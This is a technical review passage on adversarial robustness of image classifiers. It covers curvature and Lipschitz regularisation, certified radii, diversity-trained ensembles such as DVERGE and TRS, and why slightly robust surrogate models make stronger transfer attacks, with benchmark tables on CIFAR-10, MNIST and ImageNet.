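Adversarial training makes the loss much less curved. On CIFAR-10, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to $4/255$, an ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the gradient's direction changes little, PGD's extra steps add little to the single step of FGSM.

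To test whether low curvature was the cause of the robustness or a by-product, they trained for it directly. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds this penalty to the loss:

$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz,y)-\nabla_x L(x,y)\big\|_2^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))\|_2}.$$

With $h=0.01$, CURE's penalty is 1 for $\ell_A$ and 0 for $\ell_B$, the reverse of the ranking by gradient size. The step $h$ has to be finite because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's scores are zero almost everywhere. CURE measures curvature in a single direction because the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, and the gradient lies close to the most curved one. The average cosine between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

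Fine-tuning an ordinary network with CURE took only twenty passes through the training data. The resulting ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 81.2% and a robust accuracy of 36.3% under 20-step PGD at $8/255$, compared with 79.4% and 43.7% for adversarial training. For a larger network, robust accuracy was 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. The larger CURE network still had an accuracy of 41.1% under 100-step PGD and 44.5% under a query attack that used no gradients, so its robustness was probably not due to gradient masking. Lower curvature therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the robustness gained from adversarial training.

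### Penalising the worst departure from a straight line

CURE checks one point at a fixed distance. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead search the whole budget for the change at which the straight-line estimate of the loss is most wrong:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)-\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x,y)\big| .$$

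No change $\delta$ within the budget can alter the loss by more than $|\delta^\top\nabla_x L|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$. Their training objective, local linearity regularisation, penalises both parts:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\hat\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x,y)\big| ,$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the change that the search found. For $\ell_A$ and a budget of 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.5. For $\ell_B$ it is zero.

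With cross-entropy, a penalty on $\gamma$ alone also mostly limits gradient size, even though a linear loss can be steep. Cross-entropy can never fall below zero, so if the model already gives the correct label a high probability, a steep slope has to level off in the downhill direction, and that bend increases $\gamma$. Qin and colleagues prove that, up to an approximation error, $|\delta^\top\nabla_x L|$ is at most $\sqrt{2\gamma/p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. In practice, the separate gradient term still helped on some datasets, particularly ImageNet.

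Local linearity regularisation was motivated by a failure of adversarial training. When Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against only one or two PGD steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 and their strongest attack reduced accuracy to 0%. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. The networks trained on weak attacks had learned a jagged loss on which short searches failed. Local linearity regularisation penalises this jaggedness directly, so it reached 44.5% robust accuracy with only a two-step search.

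They also retrained the rival methods on one architecture and attacked them all with a stronger procedure that tries every wrong label in turn. These are the CIFAR-10 results at $8/255$:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.5% | 45.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 50.5% |
| Local linearity | 86.3% | 52.8% |

On ImageNet at $4/255$, local linearity regularisation with two search steps had a robust accuracy of 47.0%, against 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores. These were leading results in 2019, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later reached 51.6% on ImageNet with an input-gradient penalty on a newer architecture. At $16/255$, the budget of many recent transfer attacks, every ImageNet network in the 2019 comparison had a robust accuracy below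 8% under white-box attack.

The success of that later gradient penalty suggests that the trouble with $\ell_A$ is possible but not certain. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how far the loss of their ImageNet networks departed from a straight line between randomly altered copies of an image. The departure was about 100 times smaller in the gradient-penalised network than in the ordinary one, although the penalty acted only at the training images. It was smaller still after adversarial training. Perhaps a network with smooth activation functions can't easily be flat at a million images and steep between them. But random changes are a mild test, and some steep directions could remain. The smoothness penalty in TRS guards against these by searching for the steepest point near each training input.

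Lower curvature also has a drawback against transfer, since it raises the lower bound on how often attacks transfer between models with aligned gradients.

### A penalty shaped by the data

CURE and local linearity regularisation treat an input the same way wherever it lies among the data. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, penalise sensitivity more in directions that lead away from realistic inputs. For a scalar output $f$, such as the probability of the predicted class, the penalty is the average over the training inputs of

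$$\big(\Delta f(x)+s(x)^\top\nabla f(x)\big)^2 .$$

The Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ along each input coordinate. The score $s(x)$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the data's density, so it points towards more typical inputs. A separate model estimates the score. The two terms could cancel at a single input, but on average the penalty controls both. If the inputs followed a standard normal distribution, the penalty would equal the average squared gradient norm plus the average sum of all squared second derivatives.

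TASER's clearest gains are against ordinary corruption such as blur and noise. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose from 73.4% with ordinary training to 81.8%, though a plain gradient penalty reached 81.4%. To test TASER against attacks, Kozyra and Reinert added it to five versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Without data augmentation, it raised the average of AutoAttack and query-attack accuracy by 6.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points. With the usual flipped and shifted copies of the training images, adding it to TRADES cut AutoAttack accuracy from 34.4% to 25.7% and clean accuracy from 74.1% to 61.9%. TRADES with augmentation alone therefore did better than the best TASER run without augmentation, which scored 31.2%. They suspect that their score model did not fit the augmented images, but have not isolated the cause. Their theory concerns average outputs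 under a shift in the data, and they state that it doesn't guarantee robustness to attack.

### Bounding the slope everywhere

All these penalties depend on measurements at or near the training inputs. The Lipschitz constant covers the whole input space. If $z(x)$ is the list of a model's logits, its Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2\quad\text{for all } x,x'.$$

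Here and below, $L$ is this constant, not the loss. The vector $\mathbf p-\mathbf y$ in the loss gradient $J^\top(\mathbf p-\mathbf y)$ has length at most $\sqrt2$, so the slope of the loss cannot exceed $\sqrt2L$ anywhere. A model with $L=1$ could not have the loss $\ell_A$, whose slope reaches 10.

Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, as Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, which in practice rules it out for large networks. An upper bound is easy to get. When one layer feeds another, the most that the pair can stretch a change is the product of what each can stretch it, so

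$$L\le L_1L_2\cdots L_K .$$

For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix $W$, $L_k$ is the largest singular value of $W$. For ReLU units it is 1.

The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose that one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama estimated in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) that the bound for an ordinary small network was about 40 times its true constant. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector, so no layer stretches a direction that another then shrinks.

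*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of limiting each layer's sensitivity. The oldest, which Cisse and colleagues used in their Parseval networks, is a regulariser that adds $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ to the loss for each weight matrix. This term is zero only when $W$ is orthogonal, so training brings the weight matrices close to orthogonal but does not guarantee that they are. The second computes each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that keeps every singular value at or below 1, for example by dividing a matrix by its largest singular value. The third starts from orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that every update keeps them orthogonal.

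### From a margin to a certificate

Once $L$ has a known upper bound, a single forward pass yields a radius within which the model's answer cannot change. Let $y$ be the label with the highest logit, and let the margin be its lead over the runner-up:

$$M(x)=z_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}z_j(x).$$

A change $\delta$ moves the logits by some vector $d$, whose length is at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The lead of $y$ over a rival $j$ then changes by $d_y-d_j$. This is the product of $d$ with a vector that has a 1 in one place, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the lead falls by at most $\sqrt2L\|\delta\|_2$. The answer therefore stays the same whenever

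$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If $L=1$ and the two highest logits are 3 and 2, the certified radius is 0.71. Doubling all the logits doubles both $M$ and $L$, so the radius doesn't change. A model therefore can't improve its certificate merely by becoming more confident, although it can lower the input-gradient penalty that way.

Bounding the Lipschitz constant $L$ is of little use if the margins between logits are small. Tsuzuku and colleagues enlarge the margins by adding $\sqrt2cL$ to the logit of every wrong label during training, where $c$ is the robustness radius the defender wants. The correct label's logit must then exceed the others by more than that amount to achieve a low loss. If $c$ is too large, a model that gives the same output for every input minimises the loss.

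The derivation doesn't depend on how $\delta$ was produced. It holds whether the change was built on a surrogate, on the target itself or by repeated queries, and it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The evidence for an empirical penalty is that certain attacks failed, and a better attack can overturn it. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack fell from 55.3% to 49.8% when they tried every wrong label as a target.

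Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter network with orthogonal weights that reached 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of $36/255$, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. No attack within that radius can reduce its accuracy on those test images below 41.2%.

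The radius is small, however, at about 0.14 in $\ell_2$ length. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by less than one step on the 0–255 scale. Moving every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by $16/255$ produces a change about 170 times as long. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1, and its certified accuracy was 22.4%.

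The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong about an unaltered image remains wrong throughout the certified radius. The method does not work for the standard transformer, because an attention layer multiplies its input by quantities computed from that input and has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, modified versions of attention have one, but no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

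### How tight the bound should be

Most designs fix $L$ at 1 and then divide the logits by a constant in the training loss, which has the same effect as choosing a larger $L$. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, treat $L$ openly as a setting. They trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with different bounds and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and certified accuracy at $36/255$:

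| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L=1$ | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| $L=4$ | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| $L=16$ | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| $L=32$ | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| $L=128$ | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST with offset | 76.9% | 53.0% | 63.1% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 61.9% | none |

The network with the tightest bound, $L=1$, was not the most robust because it misclassified too many images even without an attack. The lack of a certificate is poor evidence that an attack exists, since the network with $L=128$ had almost no certified accuracy but still classified a third of the images correctly under AutoAttack, at a perturbation budget more than three times the one used for certification.

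LiST chooses $L$ by calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. After each pass through the training data, it finds the number $T$ by which it would have to divide the logits to calibrate the model on held-out images, then replaces $L$ with $L/T$. This tightens the bound when the model is overconfident and loosens it when the model is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, $L$ settled near 34.7, and runs from four starting values between 0.01 and 10 ended with values of $L$ within 3% of one another. The final value depends on the task and the training set. It was 14.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, and 5.2 on CIFAR-10 with only 1,000 training images.

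Calibration gives a reasonable compromise, but not the most robust model. To increase robustness, Chiron and colleagues subtract a fixed offset from the correct label's logit during training, which forces larger margins. With an offset of 3, certified accuracy rose to 63.1% and clean accuracy fell to 76.9%. Adversarial training did 19 points better under AutoAttack than LiST without the offset, at nearly the same clean accuracy, but it provides no certificate.

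## Training ensembles whose members do not share weaknesses

All the methods so far change a single network. A defender can also combine several networks into an ensemble, usually by averaging the probabilities its members give each label. This does little by itself against transferred examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, attacked ordinary ensembles of three and of eight small networks with examples built on other ensembles. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, the accuracy of both on CIFAR-10 fell from about 94% to under 10%.

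The members had learned the same task from the same images, so a change that fooled one generally fooled the rest. If their weaknesses differed, the other members could outvote the one that was fooled. Adam and colleagues also suggest running two networks with different weaknesses and treating a disagreement as a sign of attack.

### Turning the gradients apart

Adam and colleagues trained pairs of networks to have different input gradients. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct label. Training alternates between lowering the classification losses and lowering

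$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x p_1,\nabla_x p_2\big),$$

which is smallest when the gradients are perpendicular. Each network's loss is $-\log p$, so the loss gradients have the same cosine. To first order, a step along one network's gradient then leaves the other's prediction unchanged.

An attacker who targets both networks can still step in a direction between the two gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular and equal in size, an $\ell_2$ step 1.41 times as long does as much damage to each network as the original step did to one. For $N$ such gradients the factor is $\sqrt N$, or 2.8 for eight networks.

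Adam and colleagues therefore also tried to make the two networks' gradients point in opposite directions. Any mixture of the gradients that makes one network less confident in the correct label then makes the other more confident, at least over a short step. They trained 20 pairs of small networks on MNIST for each arrangement and kept the gradient sizes similar within each pair. They then attacked one network with either many small gradient-sign steps or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and tested the resulting examples on the other network.

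| Gradients | Mean cosine | Success on the attacked network (gradient sign) | Transfer (gradient sign) | Transfer (Carlini–Wagner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not regularised | 0.21 | 97–98% | 27–31% | 4–5% |
| Perpendicular | 0.00 | 95% | 12–13% | 2% |
| Nearly opposite | −0.9 | 86–87% | 44–49% | 46–49% |

Perpendicular gradients roughly halved transfer and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, but each network remained about as easy to attack directly as before. Opposite gradients greatly increased transfer. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gradients were not quite opposite, or that a step that first raises a network's confidence can overshoot the peak and land where its confidence is low.

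### GAL and DVERGE

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, introduced a gradient alignment loss, GAL, for ensembles of any size. If $g_i$ is the input gradient of member $i$, the penalty is

$$\log\sum_{i<j}\exp\big(\cos(g_i,g_j)\big).$$

The exponential gives the most weight to the pair whose gradients are most closely aligned. Because the cosine keeps its sign, the penalty keeps falling as two gradients turn past perpendicular towards opposite. But three gradients can't all be opposite to one another, and their average pairwise cosine can't go below −0.5.

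DVERGE uses altered images instead of gradient angles. Given two training images, say a dog and a ship, it alters the ship slightly until one member's internal features for it are close to that member's features for the dog. The result still looks like a ship, but that member tends to classify it as a dog. DVERGE then trains the other members to label it "ship". All the members take turns, so each learns not to depend on the fragile cues that the others use, but can still use its own. Ensemble adversarial training also uses examples built on other models, but it protects a single model and leaves the others fixed.

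At $\varepsilon=0.03$, only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one member of a three-member DVERGE ensemble also fooled another. In a GAL ensemble, over 80% transferred between two of the three members. The figure was 60–70% for ADP, which makes members spread their remaining probability differently over the wrong labels. But in one five-member DVERGE ensemble trained with larger changes, 79% of the examples built on one member fooled a particular other member.

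### TRS

The TRS method (Transferability Reduced Smooth) returns to gradients and limits their size as well as their alignment. The theorems behind it imply that low alignment at the original input is not enough if the gradients can change quickly nearby. For two members with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, the penalty at an input $x$ is

$$R_{12}(x)=\lambda_a\,\big|\cos\big(\nabla L_1(x),\nabla L_2(x)\big)\big|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\rho}\Big(\|\nabla L_1(\hat x)\|_2+\|\nabla L_2(\hat x)\|_2\Big),$$

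where all the gradients are with respect to the input.

Taking the absolute value of the cosine makes perpendicular gradients the best outcome. *TRS* points out that with a signed cosine, the ideal pair of models would react in contradictory ways to the same change. Adam and colleagues' poor results with opposite gradients are stronger evidence for the absolute value, because the *TRS* experiments never compare it with the signed cosine with everything else fixed.

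The second term penalises the steepest point near each input. The program looks for this point with six PGD steps of length $\rho/3$ that increase the sum of the two gradient norms. Training then reduces the norms at the point this search finds. The radius $\rho$ starts small and grows during training.

For an ensemble of $N$ members, the full training loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(x)+\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}R_{ij}(x),$$

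the average classification loss plus the average penalty over all pairs. The search is expensive. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 1,292 seconds with TRS and 350 seconds with DVERGE on the same type of graphics card.

The researchers trained ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks and attacked them with PGD examples built on ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight members. Each image faced 18 attempts, and the attack counted as a success if any one of them worked. These are the resulting accuracies:

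| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | MNIST, ε = 0.4 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 98.7% | 4.6% | 0.6% | 88.3% | 74.6% | 39.1% | 5.2% |
| DVERGE | 98.7% | 94.2% | 20.2% | 91.9% | 83.3% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
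| TRS | 98.6% | 95.5% | 86.4% | 86.7% | 82.3% | 65.8% | 35.8% |

In its main text, *TRS* reports these results as over 85% on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.4$, where the next best method reaches 20.2%, and over 25% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=0.06$, where all the others are below 6%. The detailed CIFAR-10 figures are higher, at 35.8% for $\varepsilon=0.06$ and 26.7% for $\varepsilon=0.07$.

The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks because handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so rounding every pixel to black or white would undo most changes of up to 0.4. That would not work for colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, TRS more than doubled the error rate on unaltered images, from 5.9% to 13.3%, although *TRS* calls the drop in accuracy on these images negligible. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, DVERGE was slightly more accurate than TRS on attacked images and five percentage points more accurate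 on unaltered ones.

To find out which part of the penalty mattered, the researchers trained ensembles with only some of it. They tested these under white-box attack, with FGSM and with 50-step PGD:

| Penalty | MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.2 | MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.15 | CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.04 | CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 30.7% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| Alignment, and gradient size at the input itself | 72.5% | 30.2% | 25.9% | 0.5% |
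| Gradient size at the steepest point only | 93.1% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Full TRS | 91.7% | 85.1% | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The CIFAR-10 ensemble trained with only the alignment penalty did best of the four under FGSM but classified nothing correctly under PGD. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can get around gradients that are favourably arranged at the starting point. Most of TRS's robustness comes from limiting gradient size near each input. Adding the alignment term raised accuracy under PGD by 4.4 points on MNIST and 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. No similar test measures the two terms separately against attacks from an outside surrogate.

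### Later attacks on the ensembles

Some earlier ensembles had looked robust only because the attacks stopped too soon. In the TRS paper's tests on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=0.01$, increasing PGD from 50 to 1,000 steps reduced ADP's accuracy from 9.0% to 2.9%, but DVERGE's only from 37.1% to 35.7% and TRS's from 50.5% to 50.2%.

However, running the same attack for more steps was not a sufficient test. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found two reasons why standard white-box attacks overestimate the robustness of ensembles. Converting scores to probabilities before averaging can leave the attacker with very little gradient to follow. And if the members' gradients point in different directions, they can cancel when added, so the attack makes little progress against any member.

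Their attack, MORA, weights each member at every step according to how easy that member is to attack. It can fool the ensemble without fooling most of its members. Suppose two members give the correct label a probability of 0.55 and a wrong label 0.45, while a third gives the wrong label 0.99. The wrong label's average probability is 0.63, so the ensemble is wrong even though two of its three members are right. Yu and colleagues found errors of this kind in ensembles that sum their members' logits.

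They tested ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS, among other ensemble defences. Most had robust accuracy at or near 0% against perturbations of up to 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Some robustness remained at smaller budgets. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ on CIFAR-10, MORA reduced the accuracy of eight-member ensembles to roughly 15% for GAL and roughly 40% for DVERGE. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had measured 38.8% and 56.5% for such ensembles with ordinary PGD.

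MORA is a white-box attack, so it does not overturn the transfer results. The attacker in those tests never used the ensemble's own gradients, so neither of the two problems could have blocked the attack. MORA does undermine the idea that an ensemble becomes hard to fool once its members stop sharing adversarial examples.

*CARE* (2024) similarly found that neither ordinary ensembles nor ensemble defences guaranteed robustness in security applications. An attack designed with the defence in mind easily defeated a simple ensemble defence, but a version that combined adversarial training with optimised weights for the members resisted such attacks. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* reports that other recent ensemble methods also add adversarial training.

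The DVERGE experiments suggest why. The table below compares eight-member ensembles on CIFAR-10. The transfer columns again use ordinary ensembles as surrogates.

| Training | Clean | Transfer, ε = 0.01 | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | Transfer, ε = 0.07 | White-box PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.9% | 63.9% | 48.9% |
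| Both | 85.0% | 82.8% | 76.8% | 57.9% | 40.8% |

DVERGE did better than adversarial training at the smallest perturbation budget, where its higher clean accuracy helped, but much worse at the largest. Combining the two gave the best result under transfer at $\varepsilon=0.03$ but reduced white-box robustness somewhat. Adding TRS to adversarial training made little difference on CIFAR-10. At $\varepsilon=0.03$, the ensemble trained with both TRS and adversarial training correctly classified 94.9% of the transferred examples whose originals it had got right, compared with 93.9% for adversarial training alone.

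### Why an outside surrogate is a different test

The penalties compare the members of one ensemble with each other. A transfer attacker brings a surrogate from outside, and its alignment with the members is another matter. Suppose the ensemble's loss is the average of its members' losses. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and member $i$'s gradient $g_i$, an $\ell_2$ step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient raises the average loss by about

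$$\frac{\varepsilon}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|g_i\|_2\cos\theta_i .$$

The angles between the members matter only because they restrict the possible values of the $\theta_i$. If the members' gradients are all perpendicular, the squares of the surrogate's cosines with them can add up to at most 1. A surrogate could therefore have a cosine of about 0.58 with each of three members. Adam and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.21 between networks they had not regularised, and a surrogate could have that cosine with each of as many as 22 members. So even when the members' gradients are perpendicular, a surrogate can be as closely aligned with every member as ordinary networks are with one another.

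Transfer rates between an ensemble's members are also a poor predictor of how well it resists adversarial examples from outside models. Only 3–6% of examples transferred between members of the three-member DVERGE ensemble at $\varepsilon=0.03$, yet examples from ordinary outside ensembles cut its accuracy from 91.3% to 51.0%. The outside test was harsher, since it made 30 attempts per image with several attacks. But under that same test, the GAL ensemble kept 39.8% accuracy although two of its members shared over 80% of their adversarial examples, while the ADP ensemble, with 60–70% transfer between members, kept none.

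When Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker surrogate ensembles trained with the same defence, accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.03$ fell further, from 51.0% to 23.8% for three-member DVERGE and from 39.8% to 13.8% for GAL. With eight members, DVERGE's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. Separate ensembles trained in the same way evidently share weaknesses, even when the members within each ensemble do not. The TRS transfer tests used only ordinarily trained surrogates, so they do not show how well TRS would resist an attacker who trained a TRS ensemble.

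Attackers can also use several surrogates at once. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* describes an attack that looks for weaknesses common to all of them. It favours altered inputs that lie close to a local optimum of the attack on every surrogate and in a region where the loss is flat. Both properties were correlated with better transfer to other models.

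## Why smoother models can be better sources of attacks

Regularisation protects a target by making its loss rise slowly as the input is perturbed. This doesn't hinder an attacker who uses the same model as a surrogate, because the attack uses its full perturbation budget along the surrogate's gradient, however small that gradient is. Ross and Doshi-Velez found in 2017 that examples built on their gradient-penalised networks fooled all their other networks. Demontis and colleagues likewise found that strongly regularised models made better surrogates.

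Low curvature helps an attack that takes many short steps. Let $r$ be the distance moved in a direction that raises the loss of every model trained on a task, and suppose that the target's loss rises by $r$. Here are the losses of two possible surrogates:

$$\ell_1(r)=r,\qquad \ell_2(r)=r+0.1\sin(50r).$$

The two surrogates' losses never differ by more than 0.1. With a budget of 0.5, short gradient steps on the first surrogate reach $r=0.5$. The second surrogate's loss has a slope of $1+5\cos(50r)$, which falls to zero at about $r=0.035$, so the attack stops there, at a small peak that is absent from the target's loss. The target's loss rises by 0.5 under the first attack and by 0.035 under the second.

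Both surrogates in this example contain the shared direction. In real networks, training for robustness also changes which directions a model responds to, and this can help or hinder transfer.

### Slightly robust surrogates

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon measured how transfer depends on the surrogate's robustness. They took ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, with $\ell_2$ training budgets from 0 to 5. They used each network to build targeted examples from 1,000 photographs, then tested them on twelve undefended networks. The table gives the share of examples that produced the attacker's chosen label, with an $\ell_\infty$ attack budget of $16/255$. CLIP is a model that matches images to written descriptions.

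| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight convolutional networks (mean) | 43% | 73% | 57% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Against convolutional networks, a training budget of 0.1 worked best. This is a tiny amount of robustness, since moving every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by $16/255$ makes a change about 240 times as long. Larger budgets made the surrogate less useful against convolutional networks, and its usefulness kept falling beyond a budget of 1. For the transformers, the best budget was larger.

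The results differed for five targets that were adversarially trained, with a budget of 3. Examples from an ordinary surrogate did not transfer to them, but attack success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues altered photographs so that the surrogate's last internal layer responded to each as it did to some other photograph, then checked whether the target's internal response changed in the same way. For one convolutional target, Xception, the average cosine between the two responses was 0.46 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.59 with a training budget of 0.1, and 0.40 with a budget of 5. All twelve targets showed a similar rise and fall.

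The researchers concluded that slightly robust networks use features that every ordinary network also uses, whereas two ordinary networks may have few features in common. They suspect that very robust networks don't use many of the fragile features that ordinary targets rely on, so attacks built on very robust networks don't change those features. All the surrogates were ResNet-50 networks, so the best training budget may differ for other architectures.

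### Smoothness gained, alignment lost

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* explains the same rise and fall in terms of gradients. Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a range of $\ell_2$ budgets and three random seeds for each. They used these networks to attack ordinary networks of other architectures. Attack success rose at small training budgets and fell at large ones, and the best training budget varied with the dataset and the size of the attack.

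They also measured each surrogate's curvature (the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second derivatives, averaged over images) and how well its gradients aligned with those of the targets. As the training budget grew, curvature dropped steeply and then levelled off, while alignment declined gradually. They argue that the early gain in smoothness outweighs the small loss of alignment, but that later the surrogate can hardly get any smoother, so the continuing loss of alignment makes its attacks transfer less well.

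The effect on curvature follows from the training objective. Adversarial training minimises

$$L(x,y)+\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)\Big].$$

If $x$ is a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and the bracket is about $\tfrac12\sigma\varepsilon^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue. Training therefore penalises curvature more heavily as $\varepsilon$ grows. At other inputs, it also penalises the size of the gradient.

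The explanation for the loss of alignment is more speculative. Adversarial training replaces the original images with altered ones, and larger budgets allow these to differ more from natural photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such data learns different gradients from one trained on the originals. To test this, they trained surrogates on data changed in other ways: blending pairs of images, pasting patches from one image into another (CutMix), masking out patches (Cutout), or softening the labels so that the correct one no longer has probability 1 (label smoothing). Blending, pasting and label smoothing greatly reduced alignment on both datasets. Masking reduced it slightly on CIFAR-10 and had little effect on ImageNette.

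The next table shows their published success rates, averaged over four ordinary targets, for untargeted attacks at $8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights, not its inputs, change slightly.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 27% |
| Cutout, strongest setting | 65% | 23% |
| Label smoothing, strongest setting | 53% | 9% |
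| CutMix, strongest setting | 19% | 8% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 58% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 95% | 68% |
| Jacobian penalty | 94% | 70% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 97% | 52% |

Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother on both datasets but made their attacks transfer less well, so smoothness alone isn't enough to make a good surrogate.

The input-gradient penalty leaves the training data unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the penalised surrogate's average cosine with an ordinary VGG-16 target was 0.139, against 0.141 for an ordinary surrogate. Since its alignment was no better, its advantage as a source of attacks presumably came from smoothness. The Jacobian penalty raised the cosine to 0.185. Sharpness-aware minimisation raised it to 0.196 but reduced curvature much less than the two input penalties did, so more of its success came from alignment.

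A penalty on slopes can lower curvature because of how the loss is built. In a ReLU network, the logits are linear functions of the input except where a unit switches on or off. Away from those points,

$$\nabla_x^2L=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf p)-\mathbf p\mathbf p^\top\big)J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $\mathbf p$ lists the predicted probabilities. Halving every slope in $J$ while keeping the predictions the same cuts the curvature to a quarter. The matrix on the right is the same one that virtual adversarial training penalises, so a network trained that way would probably also be a strong surrogate.

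The penalised surrogate had less of an advantage at smaller attack budgets. At $4/255$ on CIFAR-10, its attacks succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the ordinary surrogate, and they did worse on one target, DenseNet-121 (64% compared with 71%). At $16/255$, its attacks fooled every target more than 99% of the time. This makes sense because curvature has little effect over a short distance, and its effect grows with distance.

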